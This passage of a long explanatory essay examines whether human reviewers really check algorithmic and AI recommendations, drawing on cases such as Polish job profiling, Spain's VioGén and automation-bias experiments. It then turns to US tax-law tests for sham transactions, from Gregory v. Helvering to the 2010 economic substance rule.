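From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used a system that sorted unemployed people into three profiles, which determined what help they could get. A clerk interviewed each person and entered the answers, and the software recommended a profile. Clerks had the final say but changed fewer than 4% of the recommendations.

Accuracy can't explain this, because the profiles had no right answer. The labour ministry tuned the formula to put about 60% of people in the middle profile and 20% in each of the others, and did not estimate anyone's chances of finding work. Trust in the tool is not a convincing explanation either, since 44% of job-centre staff called it useless in their everyday work, according to an official evaluation cited in GISWatch's *Algorithms deciding the future of social rights* (2019).

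A better explanation is that disagreeing took more effort. Clerks had to justify a profile only if it differed from the recommendation, and HIIG, a Berlin research institute, notes that the rules made a person's category difficult to change. So even clerks who thought the tool was wrong would often have kept its result.

Some clerks, however, influenced the profile by choosing the answers that went into the software, sometimes steering the result towards what the unemployed person wanted. An override rate doesn't capture this, because a clerk has no reason to change a result she has already arranged. The 4% therefore understates the clerks' influence by an unknown amount. GISWatch reports that practice varied and that many clerks did leave the decision to the computer.

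Poland's Constitutional Tribunal ruled against the system in 2018, and the government dropped it the following year. The court objected that the government had used a ministerial regulation to list the personal data involved, when the constitution required a statute. Its ruling therefore doesn't settle whether the clerks' review was genuine.

### Spanish police and the VioGén risk score

Spanish police have used VioGén since 2007 to estimate whether a woman who reports violence by a partner or former partner is likely to suffer it again. An officer answers a list of questions about the case, and the resulting score helps determine how much protection the woman gets. The Secretaría de Estado de Seguridad's *Instrucción 1/2025* (2025), a Spanish government order, counts more than 7.1 million assessments.

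Officers reportedly accept about 95% of the scores, but this figure is older than the reports that cite it. The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe then her husband killed her* (2024), a reprint of a New York Times investigation, attributes it to officials without dating the data. Eticas' *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022) gives the same percentage, citing a study published in 2014, before several revisions of the questionnaire.

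Eticas, an organisation that audits algorithms, also explains that officers could raise a score but not lower it. If so, they raised about one score in 20, and the figure doesn't show how many scores they thought were too high. The 95% is not enough to establish Eticas's conclusion that officers were handing their judgement over to the system, though the conclusion may be true. One reason is that the officers had supplied the answers themselves. An officer who interviewed a woman for hours and then accepted the score may have agreed with a result based on the officer's own work.

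The system could also have been right in most cases. According to the Interior Ministry, about 8% of women with a "negligible" score and 14% of those with a "low" score reported further harm. These cases are not all errors, since low risk does not mean no risk. To know whether the officers missed something, an investigator would have to check what was in each file when they accepted the score.

Judicial reports gave the scores of 98 women who were later killed, and 55 of them had scored negligible or low. About 83% of active cases had such scores in 2024, so if the scores were unrelated to danger, roughly 81 of the 98 women should have had one. The comparison is crude because the periods differ, but it suggests that the score carried some information while still missing many women in mortal danger. The ministry objects that some of the killings took place more than a year after the first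 assessment, or that a different partner was responsible.

In one of the 98-case investigation's most detailed examples, the failure appears to have come before police approved the score. In January 2022, police accepted a low score for Lobna Hemid, and her husband killed her seven weeks later. Neighbours had heard her screams during the earlier attack, but they told the New York Times that police had not interviewed them. Reviewing the score more sceptically would have helped only if it had led an officer to go back and interview them.

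Police often lack the time for that. One police union said that in some places a single officer is responsible for more than 100 victims. Martínez Cristóbal (2026), in *El Estado algorítmico y la abdicación del criterio humano*, adds that officials have a personal reason to agree with an algorithm. An official who contradicts it must justify the decision and takes the blame alone if it goes wrong, whereas one who follows it can point to the protocol. His example is an official who lowers an abuser's risk level, which VioGén did not allow. But the argument also applies to an officer who leaves a low score unchanged, since the officer can then use the score as an excuse.

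Spanish courts have held the state responsible in at least one such case. In 2016, VioGén rated Stefany González Escarraman's risk as negligible, and a judge cited the score when refusing her a restraining order. Her husband killed her about a month later, and in 2020 her family won a verdict against the state for failing to assess the danger and protect her adequately. A new version of the system took effect on 30 June 2025. According to The Star's *Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism* (2025), it can no longer label a woman as facing no risk, and police must enter more information. These changes may improve the scores, but they don't make officers more likely to question them.

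### Twenty seconds for a military target

In April 2024, the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call reported on a system called Lavender, citing six unnamed intelligence officers. The officers said it marked people in Gaza as suspected militants, whom the army could then bomb. One recalled spending about 20 seconds on each target and approving dozens a day. The officers said the main check was whether the target was a man.

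The Israeli army denied using an AI system to identify militants. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and said analysts must independently verify that each target meets the conditions in international law and the army's own rules.

The 20 seconds could have been a final formality after a longer examination if the army is right, but if the officers are right, lower-ranking suspects never got that examination. The 20-second figure is one person's recollection, and outsiders can't tell which account is correct without the army's records.

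The officers offered a version of the "usually right" defence, saying that the army had checked a sample of Lavender's output and found it about 90% accurate. At that rate, about ten of every hundred people the system marked would be marked wrongly. Checking the target's sex would catch such an error only if the person was a woman. A quick review can still be useful if it checks for the likely mistakes, but this one did not.

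### Unread signatures before AI

Signing without reading is much older than AI decision-making. To foreclose on a home in the years up to 2010, US mortgage companies needed a sworn statement from an employee declaring personal knowledge of the loan. An employee of GMAC Mortgage testified that he signed about 10,000 foreclosure documents a month, or roughly one for every minute of the working day. He also admitted that he had not checked what he was swearing to. The press called the practice "robo-signing".

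Most of the borrowers had fallen behind on their payments, so the statements were often correct about the debt. They still failed in court because the employee had falsely sworn that he knew the facts. In 2011, Maine's highest court condemned the practice and upheld an order for the plaintiff to pay some of a homeowner's legal costs. The following year, the five largest mortgage servicers agreed to a $25 billion settlement with the federal government and 49 states over robo-signing and other abuses.

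Similarly, when an organisation claims that somebody reviewed each case, the AI system's accuracy has no bearing on whether that claim is true. A correct recommendation may mean that nobody was harmed, even if nobody reviewed the case.

Some of the best timing data comes from judges. Police in Utah apply for warrants through an electronic system that logs when a judge opens an application and when the judge decides. In *Unwarranted Warrants?* (2025), the legal scholars Miguel de Figueiredo, Brett Hashimoto and Dane Thorley used these records to study more than 33,000 applications. The median review took three minutes, and judges approved one application in ten within a minute of opening it. They eventually approved 98% of all applications.

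The innocent explanations are fairly strong in this case. Many applications are routine, an experienced judge can read a familiar form quickly, and police officers who know what judges require drop weak requests before submitting them. The judges also had more effect than the final approval rate suggests. They approved about 93% of applications on first submission, so roughly another 5% passed only after the police resubmitted them. A company that recorded only its reviewers' final decisions would miss this influence.

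Still, three minutes is a short time to decide whether police may search someone's home, and less than a minute leaves little time to weigh the evidence. These judges have legal training, secure jobs and full authority to refuse. If they sometimes approve searches in under a minute, it is hard to expect more scrutiny from a recruiter whose manager wants 400 applications finished by five o'clock.

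### What speed and approval rates can prove

Speed can show that a review did not happen. Every case takes some minimum time to open and read, and a reviewer who spends less than that cannot have considered the evidence at that moment. Cigna's denials took far less time than any plausible minimum. A regulator can find such cases without detailed logs by dividing a reviewer's working hours by the number of approvals, which gives the maximum average time per case.

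A slow approval proves much less than a fast one, because logs of this kind usually record how long a page was open, not whether anyone read it. Average times also hide the pattern the ICO found, in which managers read some candidates' answers carefully and ignored others.

Approval rates are weaker evidence than speed. Suppose an AI system is wrong in four cases out of 100. A perfect reviewer would approve the other 96. A reviewer who never opened a file and reversed four cases at random would have the same approval rate, but would probably miss every error and overturn four correct decisions. To interpret the rate, a regulator would need to know how often the system is wrong and which cases the reviewer changed. Laboratory studies have found that even careful reviewers can miss mistakes.

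A high approval rate is most informative when other evidence rules out innocent explanations. The rates in Poland and Spain are almost the same, but they support quite different conclusions. Poland's rate was suspicious because the profiles were inaccurate, so accuracy could not explain why clerks agreed with them. Spain's is ambiguous because officers shaped the scores through their answers and could change them in only one direction.

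None of these cases shows what is typical. Most became public because journalists, campaigners or lawyers suspected a problem and investigated, and there is no comparable effort to find offices where review works. Some reviewers use their discretion well. Call screeners at one US child-maltreatment hotline were less likely to follow a risk tool when it displayed the wrong score, even though they needed a supervisor's approval to override it.

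A fair estimate would need data that organisations rarely release: how long reviewers spent on each case, what information they had open, which results they changed and in which direction, and how often the original recommendation was wrong. Spain's Interior Ministry would not disclose the risk scores of the 247 women killed after a VioGén assessment, and had refused to open the algorithm to an outside audit. Outsiders also don't know how many claims Cigna's system approved, so they can't calculate its denial rate. Cigna did, however, send its medical directors a monthly scorecard showing how fast they had cleared these cases.

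## Do reviewers who try catch the AI's mistakes?

Reviewers often miss the AI's mistakes, even when they have the time and authority to disagree. Field records rarely show this, because nobody knows which of the approved recommendations were wrong. In an experiment, researchers can plant errors and count how many a reviewer catches. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which doctors reviewing AI-drafted messages to patients caught only about a quarter to a third of the planted errors.

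This matters for any legal test of review. A regulator could judge the recruiter's review by its sincerity (whether she read the application and made up her own mind) or by its effect (whether it made wrong recommendations less likely to go through). A conscientious doctor who misses two thirds of the errors passes the first test but does badly on the second.

### Why careful reviewers miss errors

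Automation bias can be very strong, even in experts. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's influence on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 20% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists did much better when the suggestion was wrong, but their share of correct ratings still fell from 82% to 46%.

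Attention also fades during long monitoring. More than 75 years ago, the psychologist Norman Mackworth asked people to watch a simulated radar display for infrequent signals. Their detection rate dropped markedly within the first 30 minutes, as *Wearable Sensor Fusion for Psychophysiological Arousal Recognition in Air Traffic Control* recounts. Psychologists still disagree about the cause. *Advances in vigilance research* (Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek, 2026) describes one theory that people use up a limited supply of attention, and another that they keep weighing the task against other things they could think about. It also cites new studies in which greater motivation and interest reduced the decline. If motivation matters that much, rest breaks alone won't keep a reviewer alert when her manager rewards only speed.

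Reviewers also miss errors because errors are rare. In an experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people searching images for a target missed 7% of targets when 50% of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 such comparisons from 29 publications. They found that people demanded more evidence before reporting a target when targets were rare, but found no reliable change in people's ability to tell targets from everything else. Feedback after every image made them demand even more evidence, probably because it mostly confirmed that there had been nothing to find.

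These were visual searches, not reviews of AI recommendations, so the size of the effect may not carry over. But *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* notes that the effect also occurs in trained radiologists and airport screeners. If it carries over to reviewing AI recommendations, a more accurate AI system would make its reviewers worse at catching the errors that remain. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) warns that adding a second reviewer may not help, because people who see the same low rate of errors may miss the same cases.

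Some errors leave nothing in the output for a reviewer to notice. *From Process to Evidence* (2026), which concerns AI-drafted legal documents, points out that a lawyer can look up a fabricated citation but can find a missing precedent only by redoing the research. The recruiter would have the same difficulty with an AI-written summary that omits an applicant's best job.

### Doctors working with a failing AI

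*Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, npj Digital Medicine, November 2026) is an unusually direct test of whether reviewers notice that an AI system has stopped working. The researchers asked 48 participants to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. The paper calls all the participants physicians, but 18 were final-year medical students. The others were 19 residents and 11 experienced doctors.

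The researchers told everyone that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation. They then lowered its accuracy in steps over four blocks of ten recordings.

| Block | AI's accuracy | AI's errors | Participants' accuracy with the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 1 false alarm | 81.45%, worse than the AI alone |
| 2 | 60% | 3 false alarms, 1 missed abnormality | Better than the AI alone, worse than people alone |
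| 3 | 50% | 3 false alarms, 2 missed abnormalities | Better than the AI alone, worse than people alone |
| 4 | 0% | 5 false alarms, 5 missed abnormalities | 58.33%, better than the AI alone, worse than people alone |

When the AI worked well, the participants using it did worse than the AI alone, and when it failed, they did worse than they would have without it. In the last block, the AI was always wrong, so anyone who realised this could have scored 100% by reversing its answers. The researchers added a clue by pairing each sound with a picture of a different recording. Only six of the 48 participants mentioned afterwards that the AI had become less reliable, rising to 18 when the researchers asked directly about changes in the system.

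Half the participants saw the AI's answer before they gave their own. The other half had to classify each sound first, and could change their answer after seeing the AI's. In the last block, the group that judged first was right only 52% of the time, compared with 65% for the group that saw the AI's answer first. The researchers had expected the group that judged first to resist the AI's errors better.

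In the group that judged first, initial answers did not become significantly less accurate as the AI got worse. Judging first kept the AI from influencing those answers, but participants often gave up a correct one a few seconds later. Their confidence in their initial answers fell during the session even though their accuracy didn't, and it fell faster than their trust in the AI. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the advertised 96% led people to doubt themselves instead of the system.

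The experiment was small, with 24 people in each group, and its results don't show how often hospital doctors would catch an AI's mistakes. A real system would seldom go from 90% to zero within 40 cases, and a doctor at a bedside can examine the patient as well as the recording. But a gradual or partial failure could easily be harder to notice than this one, and hospital doctors are busier.

### Whether it helps to judge first

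*AI Watchdog* (2026) cites more encouraging research from 2021, in which measures that interrupted automatic acceptance, such as making people commit to an answer before seeing the AI's, reduced over-reliance more dependably than explanations did. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) reports that people found the most effective versions frustrating. But *AI Watchdog* also cites a study of 373 people assessing psychiatric patients' risk of violence, in which three such measures failed. Committing to an answer first seems to help in only some tasks, and nobody has a good account of which ones.

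This weakens one kind of evidence that Colorado considered in August, a judgement the decision-maker recorded before seeing the AI's output. Such a record shows what the recruiter thought without the score, but it is little evidence of her final decision if she could still change her mind. An employer would therefore need to keep both her first judgement and her final decision.

Another option is not to let the reviewer revise the answer at all. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, studied a procedure in which a person and an AI system judge each case separately, and a second person breaks the tie if they disagree. Using more than 41,000 human decisions from ten datasets, including skin cancer diagnosis and deepfake detection, they calculated that this procedure would be more accurate than giving people the AI's advice. The advantage held in all ten datasets and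 was about 4.5 percentage points overall.

But it was worse at catching the AI's mistakes. When the AI was wrong, the procedure was right about 12 percentage points less often than people who received the AI's advice. When the AI was right, the procedure was right about 10 points more often. The AI was right 77% of the time. If those differences stayed the same, the procedure's overall advantage would disappear once the AI's accuracy fell below about 53%.

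This is because people rarely changed their minds. When their first answer was right and the AI's advice was wrong, they kept their answer 80% of the time, much better than the heart-sound experiment would suggest. But they were nearly as stubborn when they were wrong and the AI was right, adopting its answer only 34% of the time. In these datasets, no single design was best at both maximising overall accuracy and protecting people when the system fails, so an organisation has to decide which it wants from its reviewers.

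### Reviewers who disagreed and still passed on the bias

*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* reports a much larger experiment on discrimination, run by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 hiring and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each professional saw 12 pairs of real people who had earlier done sums or played a lending game, and chose one person from each pair. The professionals' pay depended on how well one of the people they chose had performed.

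Some professionals decided alone. Others received advice from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, or from a "generic" AI that strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers told the professionals which AI they had, and warned those with the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

The warning didn't make the professionals less likely to follow the AI. Those who decided alone somewhat favoured women, but those who used the generic AI discriminated against women and Italians. The fair AI removed the gender bias but not the nationality bias.

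Automation bias doesn't explain this well, because the professionals didn't follow either system closely. Even when the AI graded one applicant two points higher overall, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Gaudeul and colleagues describe this as algorithm aversion, a tendency to reject a machine's advice. The professionals' disagreements with the AI did not cancel the bias in its advice, and most of the professionals would have earned more by following either system. A regulator who looked only at how often they disagreed with the AI would still have considered them very independent.

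In follow-up interviews, participants said they would put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness, and they asked for better guidance on when to override the AI. The task was artificial, since it used sums instead of a real job and only a few euros were at stake. Still, the professionals had more warning about the system's bias than the recruiter is likely to get about bias in her system.

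### Whether people and AI do better together

Much of the debate about human review still refers to *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a meta-analysis of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people working with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better. Showing people explanations or the AI's confidence made no significant difference.

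The average hides a large split. When people were better than the AI alone, the combination beat both, by 0.46. When the AI was better, adding a person made the results worse than the AI's own, by 0.54. Two tasks from one study, with the same design and an equally accurate AI, illustrate this:

| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
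| Identifying birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know better when to trust the AI. This is a problem for legal review requirements, because organisations usually buy an AI system when they expect it to outperform their staff.

The experiments are old by AI standards. Systems have since caught up with experts in more fields, so more reviewers are probably in the position of the people judging hotel reviews. Later research has not settled the question. A 2025 review cited in *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) found that people ignore good advice more often than they accept bad advice. *Diagnostic accuracy of artificial intelligence-assisted radiology assessment of cancer* pooled 23 studies and found that clinicians detected 79% of cancers with AI and 66% without it, but the overall gain in accuracy was not statistically significant. In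 *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people who saw a model's answers did considerably better on questions the model got right, but not meaningfully better on those it got wrong.

A rejected applicant needs a reviewer who will catch the AI's mistake if it made one, but none of these averages directly measures how often reviewers do that. An AI-assisted team can become more accurate overall while the reviewer still approves most of the AI's mistakes.

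### When reviewers did catch the mistakes

The best evidence in favour of human review comes from a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff decide which reports of neglect or abuse to investigate. In August 2016, the county gave them a tool that scored each case from 1 to 20, but a technical fault made it show some wrong scores. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared the scores staff saw with those the tool should have shown.

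Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, staff investigated nearly 60% of those whose score was too low, but only around 30% of the others. The investigations mostly supported their judgement. Social workers offered services in more than half of the investigated cases with scores that were too low, compared with 15% of the others in that range.

Staff were less successful when the score was too high. The tool marked the highest-risk cases for mandatory investigation, and staff needed a supervisor's approval to close one without investigating. They investigated 66% of all cases with this label and 57% of those that had it by mistake, so they overrode wrong labels more often than labels overall but still followed most of them.

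The hotline staff had information that the faulty score did not reflect. They heard the call, and they could look up the correct records even when the tool had read them as zero. They had also made these decisions for years without a score. Participants in the heart-sound experiment had little except the recording and the AI's assessment of it. De-Arteaga and colleagues studied past decisions, so they could not vary the conditions to test which factor mattered.

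The staff may have reached the right decision by giving weight to the call and the records, without suspecting that the scores were wrong. If so, a reviewer may not need to be good at detecting AI errors, provided she has other evidence and weighs the score alongside it. That would be a reason for the recruiter to interview people or check work samples instead of rereading the CV that the system has already scored.

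Reviewers also caught most of the AI's mistakes in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), where they used an AI assistant to assess each legal requirement separately. Default judgments are court rulings against people who never responded to a lawsuit. The AI's answers in such cases may be easier to check than a prediction about someone's future. *AI Watchdog* cites five earlier studies with 731 participants, in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the problem.

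Expertise also helps. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes an experiment in which explanations from a dermatology AI lowered laypeople's accuracy by about 21% when the AI was wrong, a pattern doctors did not show. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, wrong estimates lowered the accuracy of radiologists early in their training, while advanced trainees' accuracy stayed stable. This protection has limits, as the experts in the mammogram experiment show.

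### Repairing oversight or relying on it less

Green argues that weak human review can be worse than useless, because it makes people more willing to accept a flawed system. For example, a government agency might answer critics who say its proposed algorithm makes mistakes by promising that a person will check every result. If that person can't reliably catch the mistakes, even with sincere effort, the agency has answered the objection without removing the danger.

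Green's main example is *State v. Loomis*, a 2016 case in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consider a risk score called COMPAS when sentencing, as long as they kept their own discretion. The court upheld Eric Loomis's sentence partly because the trial judge would have imposed it without the score. Green finds this contradictory. There is no reason to use the score unless it is allowed to change some sentences, and in that case the court should have asked whether it was good enough, even though judges kept their discretion.

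Most researchers who criticise human review would rather repair it than abandon it. De-Arteaga and colleagues want systems that help staff spot errors and leave staff free to disagree with them. Gaudeul and colleagues call for clear rules on overrides and regular checks of the final decisions for bias. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that hospitals and developers share the responsibility, because with monitoring tools they may be better able to detect malfunctions at scale than doctors treating patients under time pressure. In a policy brief on the EU's AI Act, Walter (2023) proposes that organisations test whether oversight prevents harm and stop relying on it where it doesn't.

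Green accepts that better design could improve oversight, but doubts that it can fix the problem. Training reduces automation bias without eliminating it, and judging whether a prediction is right can be harder than making one. He also argues that even perfect review would not justify a system that is unjust even when it works, such as police facial recognition used for mass surveillance, and that it might make such a system harder to oppose. This last argument doesn't apply to a hiring tool whose only fault is that it sometimes misjudges people.

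Green wrote in 2021 that the "vast majority" of research suggested people could not reliably perform the oversight that policies expected. That claim now looks somewhat too strong. The hotline study, which he acknowledges, and the newer study of default judgments show that reviewers can catch many errors under favourable conditions. Even in the heart-sound experiment, people got 58% of cases right when the AI alone would have got none right. But the same people would have done better without the AI, so whether that result counts as protection depends on the comparison. Laws that require human review seldom specify which comparison to use.

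Green and Walter are fairly close in practice. Green would require a government agency to publish evidence that its staff can oversee an algorithm, and to win public approval before using it. They differ more on what should follow a failed test. Suppose tests at a job centre showed that clerks caught almost none of an algorithm's mistakes. Under Walter's rule, the centre could not count the clerks as a safeguard, but it could still use other safeguards. Green would generally keep the algorithm out of the clerks' decisions, though he would allow mostly automated decisions where the algorithm is trustworthy and the decision needs little human discretion.

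## How does tax law tell a real transaction from a sham?

US courts ask about a tax deal's effects and purposes beyond saving tax, a practice that goes back to a dispute over a company that existed for six days.

### The company that lasted six days

In 1928, Evelyn Gregory owned all of United Mortgage, a company that held 1,000 shares in another company, Monitor Securities. She could sell those shares at a large profit, but if United Mortgage sold them and paid her the proceeds as a dividend, the company would owe tax on its gain and she would owe personal tax on the dividend.

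Congress did not want to tax owners who had only rearranged a business and had not yet cashed in a profit, so the Revenue Act of 1928 let shareholders receive shares tax-free if a company distributed them under a "plan of reorganization". The Act counted any transfer of assets from one company to another as a reorganisation, as long as the first company or its shareholders controlled the second immediately afterwards.

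The U.S. Supreme Court's *Gregory v. Helvering* (1935) recounts what Gregory did next:

1. On 18 September 1928, she set up a new company, Averill, in Delaware.
2. Three days later, United Mortgage transferred the Monitor shares to Averill, and Averill issued all its own shares to her. This fitted the definition of a reorganisation, so on her reading she owed no tax on the Averill shares.
3. On 24 September, she dissolved Averill and took the Monitor shares, which were all it owned.
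4. She immediately sold them for $133,333.33.

She subtracted $57,325.45 as the cost of the shares and reported the remaining $76,007.88 as a capital gain, which meant a much smaller tax bill than a dividend would have. The Commissioner of Internal Revenue, who heads the US tax authority, decided that she owed tax as if United Mortgage had paid her the full sale price as a dividend.

Gregory had met every requirement in the definition. The Board of Tax Appeals sided with her because the companies and the transfers were real and such a detailed statute left little room for unwritten conditions.

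Two higher courts disagreed. In the Second Circuit's *Helvering v. Gregory* (1934), Judge Learned Hand accepted that people may arrange their affairs to pay as little tax as possible. But he said that a sentence can mean more than its separate words, as a melody is more than its notes. Congress had wanted to spare businesses from tax when they reorganised for reasons connected with running them, but Averill never ran a business and was never meant to.

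The U.S. Supreme Court agreed. It asked whether what Gregory did, "apart from the tax motive, was the thing which the statute intended". Her wish to save tax would not have mattered if she had really reorganised a business. She lost because all she had done was transfer some shares to herself through a short-lived company.

Hand wrote that "all these steps were real" but that together they were "a sham". Courts have since used "sham" for two quite different defects.

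### Sham in fact and sham in substance

A sham in fact is a transaction that never happened as described. A sham in substance did happen, but changed nothing except the tax.

Eli Goodstein's loan is a standard example of a sham in fact. According to a Tax Court opinion reproduced by Casemine, Goodstein was an accountant and the treasurer of a Massachusetts lock company. In 1952, a Boston broker named Livingstone told him that some US Treasury notes were selling below their face value and offered to arrange the financing. On paper, Goodstein bought notes with a face value of $10 million, covering all but $15,000 of the price with his own promissory note. He then claimed a tax deduction for the interest on this debt. In *Goodstein v. Comm'r of Internal Revenue* (1958), the U.S. Tax Court refused the deduction because the arrangement had not created a debt.

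Later cases make it clearer that the earlier deals lacked a real loan. The First Circuit (1964) contrasted Livingstone's earlier deals with a newer one, in which the lender was a bank that "actually possessed funds" and the bonds did appear, if only briefly. Another opinion, reproduced by Counsel Stack, compared the Goodstein line of cases with *Stanton v. Commissioner*, which involved much the same investment. In *Stanton*, however, a bank had advanced real money and held the Treasury notes as security, and the buyer bore the risks of ownership.

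An investigator can expose a sham in fact from the facts alone. Goodstein claimed a deduction for interest on a loan, so the court could ask whether anyone had lent him the money, without having to decide what Congress wanted or what a sensible investor would do.

A sham in substance is harder to identify because the records are accurate. Money changes hands on the dates in the contract, so someone has to work out whether the transaction made any difference.

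### A loss before tax and a gain after it

In December 1953, Karl Knetsch, aged 60, bought annuity bonds from the Sam Houston Life Insurance Company for $4,004,000. He paid $4,000 and borrowed the other $4 million from the insurer. The loan was non-recourse, so if he stopped paying, the insurer could take back the bonds but could not pursue him for the rest.

The bonds grew by 2.5% a year and the loan cost 3.5%, so in the first year he paid $140,000 in interest to own bonds that would gain about $100,000. This made no sense as an investment, but the law let taxpayers deduct interest.

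He also got most of his money back. The contract let him borrow against the next year's growth in the bonds without waiting for it, so five days after the purchase he took out $99,000. He took out another $104,000 in December 1954. The figures in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Knetsch v. United States* (1960) give this result for the two years:

| | Amount |
|---|---|
| Paid to the insurer | −$294,570 |
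| Received back as "loans" | +$203,000 |
| **Result before tax** | **−$91,570** |
| Tax saving he claimed | +$233,298 |
| **Result after tax** | **+$141,728** |

All but $4,000 of what he paid was interest. He claimed a tax saving of about 80 cents for every dollar of interest he deducted, so a deal that lost money could leave him much better off.

The U.S. Supreme Court expressly put aside the trial judge's finding that tax was Knetsch's only motive, and decided the case on what he had received. He could still have had a case if the $91,570 he paid had bought him something. But if he kept borrowing against the bonds every year, as he had been doing, only $1,000 would be left to fund his annuity, enough for $43 a month instead of the $90,171 a month promised on paper from the age of 90. The Court concluded that the $91,570 was the insurer's fee for providing a "facade" of loans.

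Three justices dissented. Justice Douglas pointed out that the insurer was a real company with authority to sell these bonds, and that people often borrow at a higher rate than their investment pays. He thought fixing such abuses was Congress's job, and Congress had already ended the deduction for annuities bought after 1 March 1954. Knetsch had gone further, arguing from that cutoff date that Congress must have approved of the earlier deals. The majority answered that Congress had been writing about interest on real debts and had given no sign of wanting to protect shams.

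Douglas was right that an expected loss before tax does not by itself make a transaction a sham. Someone who borrows at 6% to buy shares with a 2% dividend may hope the price will rise. Knetsch had no such hope, because the contract fixed both rates. He argued that the bonds would have made a profit after ten years, but this assumed that he would repay the $4 million in cash, which the court considered "wholly unlikely".

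### Why Frank Lyon won

The taxpayer won a superficially similar case in the U.S. Supreme Court, *Frank Lyon Co. v. United States* (1978). Worthen, a bank in Little Rock, Arkansas, wanted a new headquarters but could not finance it in the usual way. State law capped the interest it could pay on its bonds at a rate too low to attract buyers, and banking regulators limited how much it could invest in its own premises.

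It therefore sold the building as construction went on to the Frank Lyon Company, a distributor of home furnishings, and rented it back. Lyon put in $500,000 of its own and borrowed $7.14 million from the insurer New York Life. As the owner, Lyon deducted the loan interest and the building's depreciation (its yearly loss in value).

The government argued that Lyon owned nothing and had merely lent Worthen $500,000. Several facts supported this view. For 25 years, Worthen's rent exactly matched Lyon's mortgage payments. Worthen could buy the building back for the unpaid mortgage plus Lyon's $500,000 with 6% interest, whatever the building was worth by then. Frank Lyon, the company's main shareholder, also sat on Worthen's board. A federal appeals court agreed with the government that Lyon's bundle of ownership rights was "empty".

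The U.S. Supreme Court reversed that decision, mainly because of these facts:

- Lyon alone owed the money to New York Life. If Worthen stopped paying rent, Lyon still had to pay the mortgage, and the debt on its balance sheet made it harder to borrow for its own business.
- The parties had a reason for the unusual form that had nothing to do with tax. Regulators had blocked the ordinary one, and the federal regulator had insisted on an independent owner.
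- Several investment firms had competed for the deal, and Worthen had bargained with them. If Lyon had dropped out, another investor would have taken its place.
- The government stood to lose little or no tax, because Worthen could have claimed the same depreciation if it had kept the building.

Lyon had also wanted the tax deductions, and Worthen got better terms because of them. The court accepted this because tax affects "the shape of nearly every business transaction".

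Liability for the debt separates the two cases most clearly. Knetsch could walk away from a $4 million loan by handing back the bonds, whereas Lyon had put its whole business at risk. The size of that risk is debatable, because a bank was unlikely to abandon its own headquarters, and two justices dissented. The court never said which of the many facts it listed would have been enough alone, so lawyers who wanted a checklist had to work one out from that list.

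### The two-part test

Lower courts read *Frank Lyon* as raising an objective question, whether the transaction had any substance beyond its tax benefits, and a subjective one, whether the taxpayer had a business purpose for it. For three decades, the courts disagreed about how to combine the answers.

Suppose an investor buys into an equipment-leasing deal with a realistic chance of a modest profit, but cares only about the deduction. The deal has economic effects, but the investor has no business purpose. The Fourth Circuit, in *Rice's Toyota World* (1985), treated a deal as a sham only if it failed on both counts, so this one would survive. The Eleventh Circuit was stricter. In a 2001 case that Klehr Harrison's *Tax Planning in the Economic Substance Era* (2023) quotes, it required courts to disregard a transaction with no business purpose and a tax-avoidance motive, even if the transaction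 had economic effects. The Ninth Circuit considered everything together instead of using a rigid two-step analysis, which made the result hard to predict.

Congress settled the matter in the *Health Care and Education Reconciliation Act of 2010*, which added section 7701(o) to the tax code. A transaction now has economic substance only if it meets both conditions:

- **(A) Economic substance:** the transaction "changes in a meaningful way" the taxpayer's economic position, apart from federal income tax effects.
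- **(B) Business purpose:** the taxpayer has "a substantial purpose" for entering into it, again apart from federal income tax effects.

Preng, Webber and Vasquez (2026), in *Economic Substance Has Drawn Renewed IRS Attention*, call this a "conjunctive" test because the word "and" joins the two parts. The investor in the leasing deal would now fail part (B), which concerns purpose. Someone who sincerely hoped for a profit from a deal that could not produce one would also fail the test, because that hope satisfies only part (B).

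The section applies only where the doctrine "is relevant". The Tax Court now treats relevance as a separate question, according to EY's *Tax Court requires relevancy determination when applying economic substance doctrine* (2026).

### Two brothers and a $714 million deduction

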